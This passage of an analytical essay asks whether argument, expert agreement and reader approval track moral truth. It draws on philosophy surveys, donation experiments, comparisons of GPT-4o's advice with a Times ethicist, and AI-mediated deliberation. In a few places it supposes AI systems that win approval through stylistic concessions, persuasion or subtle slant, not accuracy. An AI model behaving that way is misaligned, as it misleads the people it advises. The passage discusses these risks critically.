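The human raters did not agree closely with one another either. Pairs gave the same verdict between 57% and 78% of the time, while two people who each accepted 32% of counterexamples at random would agree 56% of the time. On a standard statistic that corrects for chance, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the pairs scored between 0.10 and 0.38. The raters did not hold long meetings to discuss their verdicts, so these figures give some idea of how much trained people agree before anyone has tried to resolve their disagreements. Drucker and Mahowald think there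 was enough agreement to show that some counterexamples really are better than others.

Over 50 rounds with a mixture of models, the definitions grew from 11 words to an average of 95. The AI judge's rating of their accuracy rose a little in the first two rounds and then levelled off. The share of counterexamples that the judge accepted fell from 48% to 9%. The definitions had become harder to attack, as a good definition should be, but they had also mostly turned into lists of special cases. Many of the repairs answered invalid objections.

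Each repair had to address only the latest counterexample, so the process did not favour definitions that captured the concept better overall. Even when Claude Opus 4.5 played every part, some definitions did not stabilise. For example, the requirement that an expert understand principles, not just have knowledge, was added and dropped about four times in each series of ten rounds.

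## Why philosophers still disagree, and what agreement would show

Philosophers have been playing something like the counterexample game for over two thousand years. They propose views, attack one another's, and keep the ones they find convincing. If argument among skilled judges favours the truth, we might expect philosophers to have agreed on some of the big questions by now.

### Convincing a neutral audience

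In his 2006 book *The Problem of Evil*, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen proposed a test for whether an argument succeeds. Hu's *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?* explains and defends this test. An argument succeeds if a debater could use it to convert listeners who had no opinion on the question, while an opponent did everything rational to prevent it. Everyone in this imaginary debate is as intelligent, logical and honest as possible, and they have unlimited time.

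*Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure* (Fischer and Tognazzini, 2007) describes two stricter tests that van Inwagen rejected as too demanding. One requires a knockdown argument from indisputable premises, and the other requires the argument to convert a determined opponent.

He thinks no argument for a substantial philosophical conclusion passes even his own test. Nobody can hold the ideal debate, so he reasons from real ones. Philosophers have long examined the famous arguments in conditions he considers close enough to ideal. If any of these arguments could convert neutral listeners, its conclusion would probably have won wider agreement than any substantial philosophical thesis has.

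Fischer and Tognazzini find it puzzling that van Inwagen rejects other tests because no argument would pass them, then adopts a test that no argument would pass either. They suggest counting an argument as a success if it makes a neutral listener somewhat more inclined to accept the conclusion. By that standard, the argument for an enormous population of barely happy people could succeed by raising a neutral listener's confidence in its conclusion from 50% to 60%.

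Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath object that even a perfect argument would fail van Inwagen's test. Suppose an argument leads in a few obvious steps from things everybody knows to an important conclusion. Ideal listeners, who know those things and reason flawlessly, would already have drawn the conclusion. The argument would fail the test because no neutral listeners would be left to convert.

Hu replies that people can know two things without ever thinking about them together. Most of us know that flowers are the reproductive organs of plants and that people take flowers to graves, but few have concluded that people take reproductive organs to graves. Kelly and McGrath anticipated this reply, and could say that listeners with unlimited patience would already have worked through every small combination of facts they knew. Hu answers that van Inwagen can stipulate that the listeners' unlimited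 time starts only when the debate begins. This probably saves the definition, but the objection still shows that the definition is odd, because whether an argument is good should not depend on whether anyone is left for it to persuade.

Van Inwagen's test counts an argument as successful if it would persuade an ideal audience. Because that audience shares the common beliefs of its time and culture, he accepts that a successful argument may have a false conclusion. He allows that an argument that space is infinite might have convinced ideal listeners in the eighteenth century but not ideal listeners today. An argument against letting women vote might also have passed the test, if it relied on what nearly everyone then believed about women.

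We also can't be sure which arguments would persuade an ideal audience. A review of *Being, Freedom, and Method*, the collection that contains Kelly and McGrath's chapter, remarks that probably only God could know what such an audience would conclude. Disagreement among real philosophers is weak evidence about this, because their careers, loyalties and limited patience can also influence what they conclude.

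### Why arguments rarely end the dispute

Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, asks how far philosophers have come to agree. His measure, "collective convergence to the truth", is how much agreement on the correct answers has grown since some past date, for the questions that people in the field considered most important then. The questions have to come from the past because people stop calling a question important once they have settled it.

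Chalmers argues that philosophers have converged less on the truth about their big questions than mathematicians and natural scientists have about theirs. He can observe that philosophers agree less, but not whether the views each group agrees on are true. He therefore adds the premise that when scientists agree, they are at least as likely to be right as philosophers are when they agree.

Chalmers makes a rough comparison between mathematics and philosophy using two lists of problems. David Hilbert posed 23 problems for mathematicians in 1900, and by 2014 they had clearly solved about ten and partly solved another seven. None of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy* had led to universal agreement by then, and almost none had come close.

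Chalmers explains the disagreement by noting that philosophical arguments nearly always contain a premise that opponents can reject without giving up much else. A mathematician who rejects a standard axiom to avoid an unwelcome theorem also has to give up the large part of mathematics that depends on it. But a philosopher who dislikes the conclusion of the population argument can deny that adding modestly happy people never makes things worse. That denial is a little surprising, but colleagues will still take the philosopher seriously.

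Arguments therefore tend to make theories more sophisticated instead of eliminating them. Critics of utilitarianism point out that a simple version would require a surgeon to kill one patient and use the organs to save five. Many utilitarians reply that people should follow ordinary moral rules in daily life, because this has better results than calculating case by case. Few people now defend the simple version, but utilitarianism still has supporters.

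This process favours theories that clever people can defend without accepting implications they find intolerable. It removes contradictions and careless formulations. But resourceful defenders can sustain a false theory indefinitely, and it may look as good as a true one.

Chalmers thinks philosophers are better at agreeing on what is false than on what is true. One example is the theory that knowledge is simply justified true belief. Someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock may have a justified true belief, but doesn't seem to know the time. Even this agreement may be weaker than it looks. In a 2020 survey, 24% of the roughly 1,000 philosophers who answered a question about the analysis of knowledge accepted or leaned towards justified true belief.

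Philosophers may also disagree because there is no truth for them to converge on. Chalmers has some sympathy with this view about ethics, but notes that it doesn't explain why philosophers also disagree about moral realism itself. Philosophers would also disagree about ethics if there were moral truths that were hard to find.

### Eleven years of philosophical opinion

Chalmers and David Bourget ran the PhilPapers survey, which asked 931 philosophers at leading departments for their views in 2009. They repeated it in 2020, when 648 people from comparable departments answered. The table gives the percentages for two questions about ethics. Deontologists think some acts are wrong even when they would have the best consequences. Consequentialists think only consequences matter in the end, and virtue ethicists think the central question is what a good person would be like. The last two columns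 cover only people who answered both times.

| Answer | 2009 | 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 25.9 | 22.5 | 22.8 | 20.8 |
| Consequentialism | 23.6 | 21.3 | 29.4 | 23.7 |
| Virtue ethics | 18.2 | 18.2 | 16.0 | 18.7 |
| Other answers | 32.3 | 38.0 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| Moral realism | 56.4 | 59.9 | 54.9 | 56.4 |
| Moral anti-realism | 27.7 | 25.8 | 30.6 | 27.6 |
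| Other answers | 15.9 | 14.3 | 14.5 | 16.0 |

No theory of right action gained ground among the comparable departments. The "other" category, which includes people who skipped the question or accepted more than one theory, grew partly because the 2020 survey made it easier to choose several answers. Moral realism gained three or four points, but only 27% of those invited in 2020 replied, so a change in who replied could easily explain the gain.

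Among people who answered the survey twice, the biggest change in the table was a fall of nearly six points for consequentialism. On most questions, the group's overall balance of opinion hardly moved. Many individuals may still have changed their minds, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. But if good arguments were steadily winning people over to one side, the totals should show it, though eleven years may be too short to see this.

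### The order in which philosophers hear the cases

Philosophers often test a moral theory against their judgments about particular cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, examined how stable those judgments are. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields.

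In one case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless somebody flips a switch that sends it down a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push someone into the boxcar's path or, in the version half of the participants saw, to use a lever that drops the person through a trapdoor. Participants rated both cases in random order, on a scale from extremely good to extremely bad.

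Most of the philosophers said they were familiar with the famous question of whether the two cases differ morally. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% gave both cases the same rating when they saw the switch first, and 56% did when they saw it second. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 30% of these specialists would have given a different verdict in the other order. This comparison includes only 99 of them, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. The other philosophers shifted less, from 42% to 52%, but the difference from the specialists could be due to chance.

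Schwitzgebel had suggested an explanation after an earlier experiment, which he summarised in *Instability of Philosophers' Judgments* (2011). People's judgments about pushing are fairly firm, but their judgments about the switch are not, so those who have just condemned the push tend to judge the switch more harshly to match.

Wording mattered even more. Suppose a disease will kill 800 people. One programme would certainly save 200 of them, and another has a one in four chance of saving everybody but otherwise saves nobody. When the first such choice they saw was described in terms of lives saved, 32% of the philosophers took the gamble, compared with 79% when it was described in terms of deaths, although the options were the same. The effect was about as large among the other academics.

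Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took nearly twice as long, but the order and wording of the cases influenced them just as much. Philosophers who claimed expertise on the cases, or said they already had stable opinions about them, were influenced no less.

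A minute or two of reflection is very little compared with a career, and philosophers don't publish their first reactions. General principles may also be steadier than judgments about cases. In the earlier experiment, 62% of philosophers who saw the cases in one order agreed that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than doing so as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who saw them in another order. But the larger 2015 study found no such difference, with 59% and 62% agreeing.

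The boxcar cases may also be unusually sensitive to order. The 2020 PhilPapers survey found an order effect for a similar pair, but no reliable effect for nine other pairs of related questions. So these results don't show that philosophers' opinions generally depend on what they read first. But philosophers have studied few moral cases as thoroughly as these, and their expertise didn't prevent the order effect.

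### Eleven judges

If philosophers came to agree on a moral question, their agreement might or might not be evidence that they were right. The Marquis de Condorcet described a case in which it would be evidence in his jury theorem of 1785. Suppose 11 judges choose independently between two answers, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will then be right about 75% of the time. With 101 judges, this rises to about 98%.

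The improvement depends on the voters judging independently. Suppose six of the 11 always vote the way their old teacher would, and the teacher is also right 60% of the time. Those six decide every vote, so the group does no better than the teacher alone. If only five follow the teacher and the rest judge independently, the majority is still right only about 62% of the time. If all 11 consulted a persuasive AI adviser and adopted its answer, their unanimous vote would be no better evidence than the adviser's opinion.

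Philosophers share teachers, books and journals, and they hire people whose arguments impress them. Agreement among specialists can also depend on who chose to enter the field. Among philosophers who took a side in 2020, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion believed in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. The specialists may have been persuaded by arguments that others don't know well, but religious people may also be more likely to choose that speciality.

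When judges are wrong more often than they are right, their majority is even less likely to be right than a single judge. If each of the 11 has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 25% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that figure. With an answer key, we could measure whether our judges were right more than half the time.

In 2020, 70% of the philosophers at comparable departments who took a side on moral realism were realists. If they judged independently and each was more likely to be right than wrong, a majority that large among hundreds of people would practically prove moral realism, whereas it would practically refute it if each was more likely to be wrong. If you are 80% sure that philosophers are better than chance on this question and have no other evidence, you should be about 80% sure of moral realism, and surveying another 10,000 philosophers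 could not make you much surer.

We can learn more from disagreement than from agreement. If each philosopher had a 60% chance of picking the right theory of right action, about 60% of them would have picked the same one. No answer in the table reached 40%, so the average philosopher's chance of being right must be well below 60%. Even without an answer key, a survey can show that judges are unreliable, but it cannot show that they are reliable.

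### Parfit's mountain and Huemer's trend

Derek Parfit claimed in *On What Matters* (2011) that if everyone knew the relevant facts, understood the arguments and was free from distorting influences, they would have similar moral beliefs. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he had pointed out that non-religious ethics was a young subject, which many people had studied systematically only since about 1960. On this view, present disagreement is weak evidence of where ethics will end up.

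Parfit also tried to show that three rival theories were closer than they seemed. The first was Kant's ethics. The second was contractualism, the view that we should follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The third was rule consequentialism, the view that we should follow the rules that would make things go best if everyone accepted them. Parfit revised each theory to remove what he saw as its faults, and argued that the revised versions support the same principles. He compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain on different sides.

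Parfit revised the theories himself, using his own judgment to decide what counted as a fault, so their agreement is less impressive than it would be if three groups had arrived at the same principles separately. Some Kantians replied that he had removed much of what they valued in Kant. His claim about good conditions is also difficult to test, because its defenders can blame any remaining disagreement on a distorting influence that nobody has noticed yet.

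In a 2016 paper, Michael Huemer argued that societies with very different traditions have moved in the same liberal direction over the past few centuries. Many have abolished slavery, stopped using torture as a legal punishment and given women the vote. Genetic evolution is too slow to explain this, and random cultural change should have taken societies in different directions. Huemer thinks the best explanation is that people have gradually corrected their moral mistakes.

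Critics can answer that these societies had other things in common. Most became richer, more educated and more dependent on trade, and powerful liberal countries spread their institutions by example, pressure and conquest. Any of these could have moved many societies in the same direction, whether or not it was the right one. Huemer can reply that power and wealth may explain how liberal ideas spread, but not why the early reformers accepted them, sometimes suffering greatly for it. Historians could test the explanation based on power by looking for societies that adopted similar values with little outside influence. Finding some would count against it, but wealth or education might still have changed values in each society separately.

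It is also unclear how much of the trend came from philosophical argument. Chalmers suggests that philosophers may have reached consensus on whether all people are equal, but that their agreement reflects a wider change in society. If philosophers agree because society changed, their agreement adds little to the evidence the change itself provides.

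## Moral arguments and advice chosen by readers' approval

Philosophers who read the same books and hire one another may share the same mistakes. Researchers have also tested moral arguments and advice on much larger groups of ordinary readers, measuring how much money the readers gave away or how highly they rated the advice.

### A contest to make people give

In experiments that Eric Schwitzgebel ran with two colleagues, moving stories about children rescued by charities raised donations, but ordinary philosophical arguments did not. *Engaging Charitable Giving* (2022) suggests that appeals succeed when they engage people's emotions, imagery and interest. Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues, however, found in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* that a philosophical argument raised giving about as much as an emotional appeal with a picture.

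Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman wondered whether the failed arguments had simply been badly written. They offered $1,000, half of it to go to charity, for an argument that worked. They wanted philosophical arguments without stories or named individuals. From 90 submissions they chose 20, tested them on about 2,400 people, and then compared the best five with a passage from a school science textbook. Each reader had a one in ten chance of winning $10, and had to decide beforehand how much of it to give to one of six charities.

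People who read the textbook gave $2.58 on average. Those who read one of the five arguments gave an average of between $3.32 and $3.98, depending on the argument. The winning argument, by Matthew Lindauer and the philosopher Peter Singer, led the other four by so little that the difference could be due to chance.

Their argument is about trachoma, an infection that slowly blinds people. A $25 donation can prevent one person from going blind. Most of us would pay $25,000 or more, if we could afford it, to save our own child's sight. The suffering of children in poor countries must matter more than a thousandth as much as our own child's, so it is good to give.

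People can check the first step. Singer and Lindauer took it from a study that put the cost of a treatment at $7.14 and its cure rate at 77%, or about $9 per cure, and they raised the figure to be cautious. The step about a thousandth is a moral claim that few people would want to deny. The link between these two steps is the weakest point. A critic could reply that parents pay so much because they owe their own children something they owe nobody else, so the sum is a poor measure of how much a child's suffering matters.

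The contest shows that arguments for giving can persuade people to donate, but not that those arguments have a truth advantage, because every entry argued for the same side. One commenter proposed the opposite contest, for the argument that best persuades people to keep the money. If the winner of that contest had lowered donations by as much as Lindauer and Singer's argument raised them, readers' generosity would have depended on which contest the organisers chose to hold. Schwitzgebel accepts that some people may have donated who shouldn't have. The readers were online workers, and in the first round, early in the pandemic, about a quarter reported moderate or significant financial hardship.

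### What the successful arguments had in common

The researchers later tested all 90 arguments on about 9,000 people. In *What types of argument convince people* (2024), Schwitzgebel compares the average donation after arguments with and without each of 20 features. These are six of them:

| Feature of the argument | Arguments with it | Donation with it | Donation without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions children | 27 | $3.76 | $3.26 |
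| Stresses how much a dollar helps the poor | 36 | $3.65 | $3.25 |
| Names a particular hardship, such as blindness | 49 | $3.56 | $3.23 |
| Cites experts' views | 27 | $3.47 | $3.39 |
| Answers specific objections | 19 | $3.29 | $3.45 |
| Appeals to the reader's self-interest | 22 | $3.22 | $3.49 |

Features often occurred together, so a simple comparison can credit one with the effect of another. An appeal to equality ranked first in the full list, for example, but only four arguments included one. *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, by Schwitzgebel, Cushman and two colleagues, reports from a fuller analysis that arguments worked better when they mentioned children, described the specific impact of a donation or emphasised large benefits at low cost. Mentioning the equivalence of persons and answering objections were among the less predictive features.

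Some of this bears on whether people ought to give. On almost any moral view, the case for helping is stronger when a small sacrifice does a lot of good. It may also matter that the recipients are children, since a child whose sight is saved benefits for longer, but readers might well respond to a mention of children even where age made no difference. Many arguments for giving to distant strangers depend on the premise that people matter equally, yet mentioning it had little effect. Answering the best objections gives readers more to judge by, but it did not make arguments more persuasive.

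The most successful of the 90 arguments raised an average of $4.88, give or take about 50 cents. It adapts the argument from the study by Lindauer and colleagues, opens in capital letters, and includes a promise that reading it "will change you". Its reasoning is that we would save a child drowning in front of us, that distant children matter just as much, and that we feel less for them only because we evolved in small groups. It also includes the claim that $5 can save a life by buying one mosquito net. One net can save a life, but the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2019 that preventing one death by handing out nets cost about $2,300, or some 460 donations of $5. Saving a life for $2,300 is still a strong reason to give, but a contest scored only on donations cannot penalise the exaggeration and may have rewarded it.

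### Rating a chatbot against "The Ethicist"

Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, answers readers' moral dilemmas in "The Ethicist", a column in the *New York Times*. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues compared his advice with that of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes two studies from an early version of the paper. In the first, 501 American adults rated moral explanations by an older model slightly above those written by other participants. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the column. They found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

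Nobody told the participants that some of the text came from an AI, but they could often tell. GPT-4o used more positive and more moral language than Appiah, which could explain part of its lead. A similar dispute followed *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), in which 299 adults rated moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people. They rated GPT-4's evaluations higher, but undergraduates wrote the human ones, and *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes GPT-4's higher ratings to its style.

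In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tried to reduce the difference in style by showing GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. Three groups judged advice on 20 dilemmas from the column without knowing its source. When people rated one piece of advice at a time, Appiah and GPT-4 scored about the same. When they chose between the two, GPT-4 won 60% of choices by people recruited online, 51% by business students, and 56% by a small panel of clergy and academics. Only the 60% result clearly differs from an even split.

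In a further experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues varied what participants knew. Some participants were asked in advance whether they would want advice from a human expert or an AI, and they chose the AI for 27% of the dilemmas. Others read both pieces of advice and chose the more useful one. They picked the AI's 47% of the time when labels showed the source, and 54% when there were no labels. The texts were the same, so at least 7% of the choices depended on the label. Participants were judging the usefulness of advice they had just read, so they had less need to rely on the source's reputation, which can be a sensible guide in other cases. *A moral Turing test* also found that people agreed more with moral justifications they believed a human had written, regardless of who had written them.

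These comparisons with Appiah used models from 2023 and 2024. Meincke and Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton that they would be curious to see whether repeating the work now would change the results. Newer models would probably get higher ratings, but that would not show that they were better at ethics. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that casual readers may reject an answer that Appiah reached after long thought, and that there is no reason to trust their judgment over his. Terwiesch concedes in the same article that a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that its advice is good.

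Readers who rate moral advice as "morally correct" are reporting that they agree with it. Suppose a newspaper in a slave-owning town in 1850 had printed two answers to a man who had found a runaway slave hiding in his barn. Most subscribers might well have rated the advice to hand the runaway over as more morally correct. An adviser who could predict subscribers' opinions would have scored highly, and so would a model trained on their ratings.

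### Checking a forecaster and checking a moral adviser

The philosopher Michael Cholbi argues that people who need moral advice can't tell whom to ask for it, which he calls the credentials problem. Someone who knows nothing about meteorology can learn whether to trust a weather forecaster by comparing a few months of predictions with the weather. In Cholbi's view, nobody can check a moral adviser this way, because the result of moral expertise is good advice, and recognising good advice takes moral expertise. Experts could identify one another, but he thinks they don't need the help.

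Sarah McGrath argues that an eye exam can settle whose eyesight is poor, but no such independent check exists for moral vision. According to *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman, 2014), which challenges her argument, this leaves people with controversial views unable to regard their own moral judgment as more credible than other people's.

Nguyen generalises the problem in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* with the idea of a cognitive island, a field with no test that outsiders can read and no link to another field that has one. Nguyen thinks ethics and the appreciation of free jazz are likely examples. Outsiders can't judge particle physics directly either, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors work. Nguyen also lists number theory among the fields that outsiders can't judge directly, since a good proof looks like gibberish to them.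 Outsiders can now test a proof with a proof checker, but ethics has no equivalent.

Nguyen thinks Cholbi goes too far, because hardly anyone is a complete moral novice. You might know that you tend to miss when a joke about race is hurtful. If a friend shows good judgment on the matters you can assess, you have some reason to trust them on the one you can't. You can even recognise that someone has better judgment than you, for example if an academic adviser keeps giving you arguments that you hadn't thought of but accept once you consider them. In both cases, though, you rely on your own moral judgment to choose whom to trust.

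### How a bad start gets worse

A small calculation shows where this leads. Suppose that moral questions have correct yes-or-no answers, that you are right on a share *p* of them, and that an adviser is right on a share *q*. If your mistakes are unrelated, you will agree on a share

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

of the questions. Now suppose that you have to choose between two advisers and pick the one who agrees with you more.

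| Share you get right | Agreement with an adviser who is right 90% of the time | Agreement with an adviser who is right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66% | 42% |
| 40% | 42% | 54% |

If people choose the adviser who agrees with them most, a person who is right 70% of the time picks the good adviser and improves. A person who is right 40% of the time picks the bad one, adopts that adviser's views, and is then right only 30% of the time. An adviser who is right just 10% of the time would now seem even better, because they would agree on 66% of questions. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and gives the example of a Ku Klux Klan member looking for moral guidance. People can be honest and careful and still get steadily worse this way, whereas most accounts attribute echo chambers to lazy listeners or manipulative broadcasters.

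Like the votes of Condorcet's judges, readers' ratings of GPT-4o's advice are a guide to the right answer only if people start out right more than half the time. Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, thinks that the average person does at least somewhat better than chance on moral questions. That is easier to believe about whether to tell a friend that her husband is unfaithful than about whether a trillion barely happy people are better than ten billion very happy ones.

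Even if some people can find good advisers, they can't prove to others that those advisers are good. Nguyen points out that arch-conservatives and ultra-liberals will choose different moral experts, so they can't settle a dispute by consulting one. A company that wanted to certify an AI system as a good moral adviser for everybody would have the same problem. It could use Meincke and colleagues' panel of clergy and academics, or the expert graders who rate philosophical critiques, but someone would first have to choose the experts.

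### What a layperson can check

Lohmar offers a way to identify better moral judges without knowing the answers. When you face a hard decision, such as how much to give to charity, you gather facts, compare similar cases, look for bias and talk to people you respect, because you expect to judge better afterwards. Moral philosophers spend far more time on such work, know the existing arguments and face trained critics, so they should be more reliable than the average person. Lohmar allows that philosophers have biases, but doubts that these cancel out all their advantages.

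The argument gives some reason to prefer advisers who prepare in this way, but only if the preparation works. The ethics professors had plenty of it, and the order of the boxcar cases still swayed them. Looking for particular faults is safer, and a layperson can detect several of them.

You can test moral advice for inconsistency by putting the same dilemma to an adviser twice, in different words, and seeing whether the advice changes. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that an early version of ChatGPT failed this kind of test, and that its advice swayed people anyway. You can also check for factual errors, such as the claim that $5 saves a life, and for self-interest. A fundraiser paid on commission may be right that you should give, but you can ask whether they would say so for free. Similarly, you can ask whether the company behind a chatbot profits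 from its advice. Another test is to ask an adviser to state the case against their own view, and then ask people who hold the opposing view whether the summary is fair.

An adviser who fails these tests deserves less trust, though one who passes them may still care about the wrong things. The tests are also most useful to people who apply them. Readers in the charity experiment gave no more when an argument dealt with objections, so an author who wanted donations had no reason to address them.

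### Conceding a point

Stating the other side fairly may persuade people better in a conversation. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta". In *Change My View*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia analysed 3,051 of these debates, containing nearly 300,000 comments. A language model labelled the strategies in each reply, and the researchers estimated how each strategy was related to the chance of a delta. A positive estimate means that the strategy was associated with more changes of mind.

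| Strategy | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 |
| Establishing credibility | +0.07 (could be chance) |
| Using logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 |
| Deflecting | −0.48 |

In one debate, someone argued that a well-paid, unpleasant job is better than an enjoyable job with lower pay. A reply that began by pointing out a flaw in this reasoning failed. The reply that succeeded agreed that more money helps up to a point, then argued that enjoying the work matters more after that.

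Freeborn and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people interpret evidence through background assumptions. Suppose a claim is 90% likely to be true if a certain witness is reliable and 30% likely if not. Alice is 90% sure the witness is reliable, and Bob is 20% sure. Alice should then give the claim a probability of 84% and Bob 42%. If someone first gets them to agree more about the witness, they will disagree less about the claim. Conceding a point may bring people closer in this way by establishing common ground.

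The evidence for this explanation is limited. People checked only a small sample of the labels, and the researchers did not control for the length or topic of the replies. Concessions may be more common in debates where the two sides were already close. The negative figure for logic and evidence may reflect how the model applied that label, and Freeborn and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from it.

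Even if the explanation is right, it concerns agreement, not truth. Bob could raise his probability that the witness is reliable to 80%, which would raise his probability for the claim to 78%. Or Alice could lower hers to 30%, which would lower her probability for the claim to 48%. Either change would shrink the gap between them on the claim from 42 points to 6, whether or not the witness is reliable.

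A willingness to concede is normally a good sign in an adviser, because admitting that an opponent has a point can weaken the adviser's own case. It would be a much weaker sign in a model trained on deltas, because such a model could learn to open every argument with a small concession, even when arguing for something false.

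## Public deliberation, where agreement or fairness stands in for truth

On r/ChangeMyView, the person who posted the opinion decides whether a reply succeeded. A jury, committee or parliament has to settle on an answer together, and its members may disagree about which argument was best. Psychologists have studied when a member with the right answer gets the group to adopt it.

### When one correct person is enough

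Patrick Laughlin arranged the tasks that groups face on a scale. At one end are problems with a solution that a member can demonstrate to the others, such as finding the area of a circle. At the other end are matters of judgment, such as which painting should win a prize. In 1986 he and Alan Ellis set out four conditions for demonstrating a solution:

- The group agrees on a system of ideas for solving the problem, such as algebra.
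- It has enough information to solve the problem within that system.
- Members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution.
- Members who can solve it have the ability, motivation and time to show the others.

When these conditions hold, one correct member usually persuades the others. In a well-known logic puzzle, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards that must be turned over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Most people choose E, or E and 4. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of students working alone solved a puzzle of this kind, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. If each member had a 9% chance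 of solving it alone, only about 40% of the groups would have contained a solver, so some groups apparently worked it out together.

On matters of judgment, the majority usually wins. Whether a defendant committed a crime is a question of fact, but jurors can rarely demonstrate the answer. Studies of criminal juries have found that the side with a majority on the first ballot gets its verdict about nine times in ten.

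How often a group is right depends heavily on whether one correct member can convince the rest or the group follows its majority. Suppose each of five people has an independent 30% chance of having the right answer. If one correct member is enough to convince the rest, the group will be right 83% of the time. If the group follows its majority, it will be right 16% of the time, compared with 30% if it adopted the answer of a member picked at random.

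In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991) used a task that mixes demonstration and judgment. People had to work out a hidden rule about playing cards, such as "8s only" (an example from *Group deliberation*). If the eight of diamonds fits the rule, the rule might be eights, even numbers or diamonds. If the four of diamonds fits too, anyone can show that the rule isn't "8s only", but the group still has to judge between the remaining rules. Groups of four did as well as the best of four people working alone at avoiding rules that the evidence had excluded, but only as well as the second best at finding the correct rule.

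Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, point out that few studies had directly observed these groups' discussions, so it was unclear how often members with the correct solution demonstrate it.

A group discussing whether inheritance tax is fair fails the first condition, because its members disagree about which principles should settle the question. Someone can still demonstrate that another member's principles conflict, much as a counterexample rules out a proposed rule. After that, we should expect the majority to prevail, whether or not it is right. Laughlin's scale also groups questions that have no correct answer with questions whose correct answer nobody can demonstrate. The majority would probably win in both cases, so we can't infer from its victory which kind of question the group was discussing.

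### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) describe an AI system that helps groups find a position they can share. They built it from Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher who ties the rightness of norms to free agreement.

Each member of a group of about five privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted many possible group statements. A second model, trained on people's earlier rankings, predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions in a simulated election to pick the leading drafts, which the members then ranked themselves. They criticised the winner, and the system used their criticisms to draft and select a revised statement.

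In one experiment, a member of each group acted as a mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement that the others preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals. The machine's statements were longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

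Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's, so a group split four to one scored 60 points and a group split three to two scored 20. Scores rose by about 8 points on average, roughly as if one person had joined the majority in one in five groups split three to two. In the first main experiment, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not change when people only read and rated one another's opinions, without a mediator.

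In groups that disagreed, minorities made up 29% of members on average, and the machine's first statements gave their opinions a weight of 29%. That weight rose to 36% in the statements written after the criticisms. People's own views still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. On five of its nine questions, they found some evidence that opinion moved in a consistent direction across the groups.

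| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

People may have moved toward these positions because they had better arguments, or because the machine's wording favoured them. The researchers found no significant link between the lean of the machine's statements and the direction in which people moved, which counts against the second explanation. But other systems do carry this risk. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that several families of language models add a slant when they draft or improve people's texts on contested topics.

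### What winning endorsement selects for

Suppose five people are discussing the voting age, and the machine has drafted three statements: lower it to 16, keep it at 18, or lower it for local elections only. Two people want 16, two want 18, and all four rank the local option second. The fifth person likes the local option best, so it beats each of the others by three votes to two. If the fifth person preferred 16 instead, that statement would win by the same margin. When opinions lie along a line like this, the statement preferred by the person in the middle wins.

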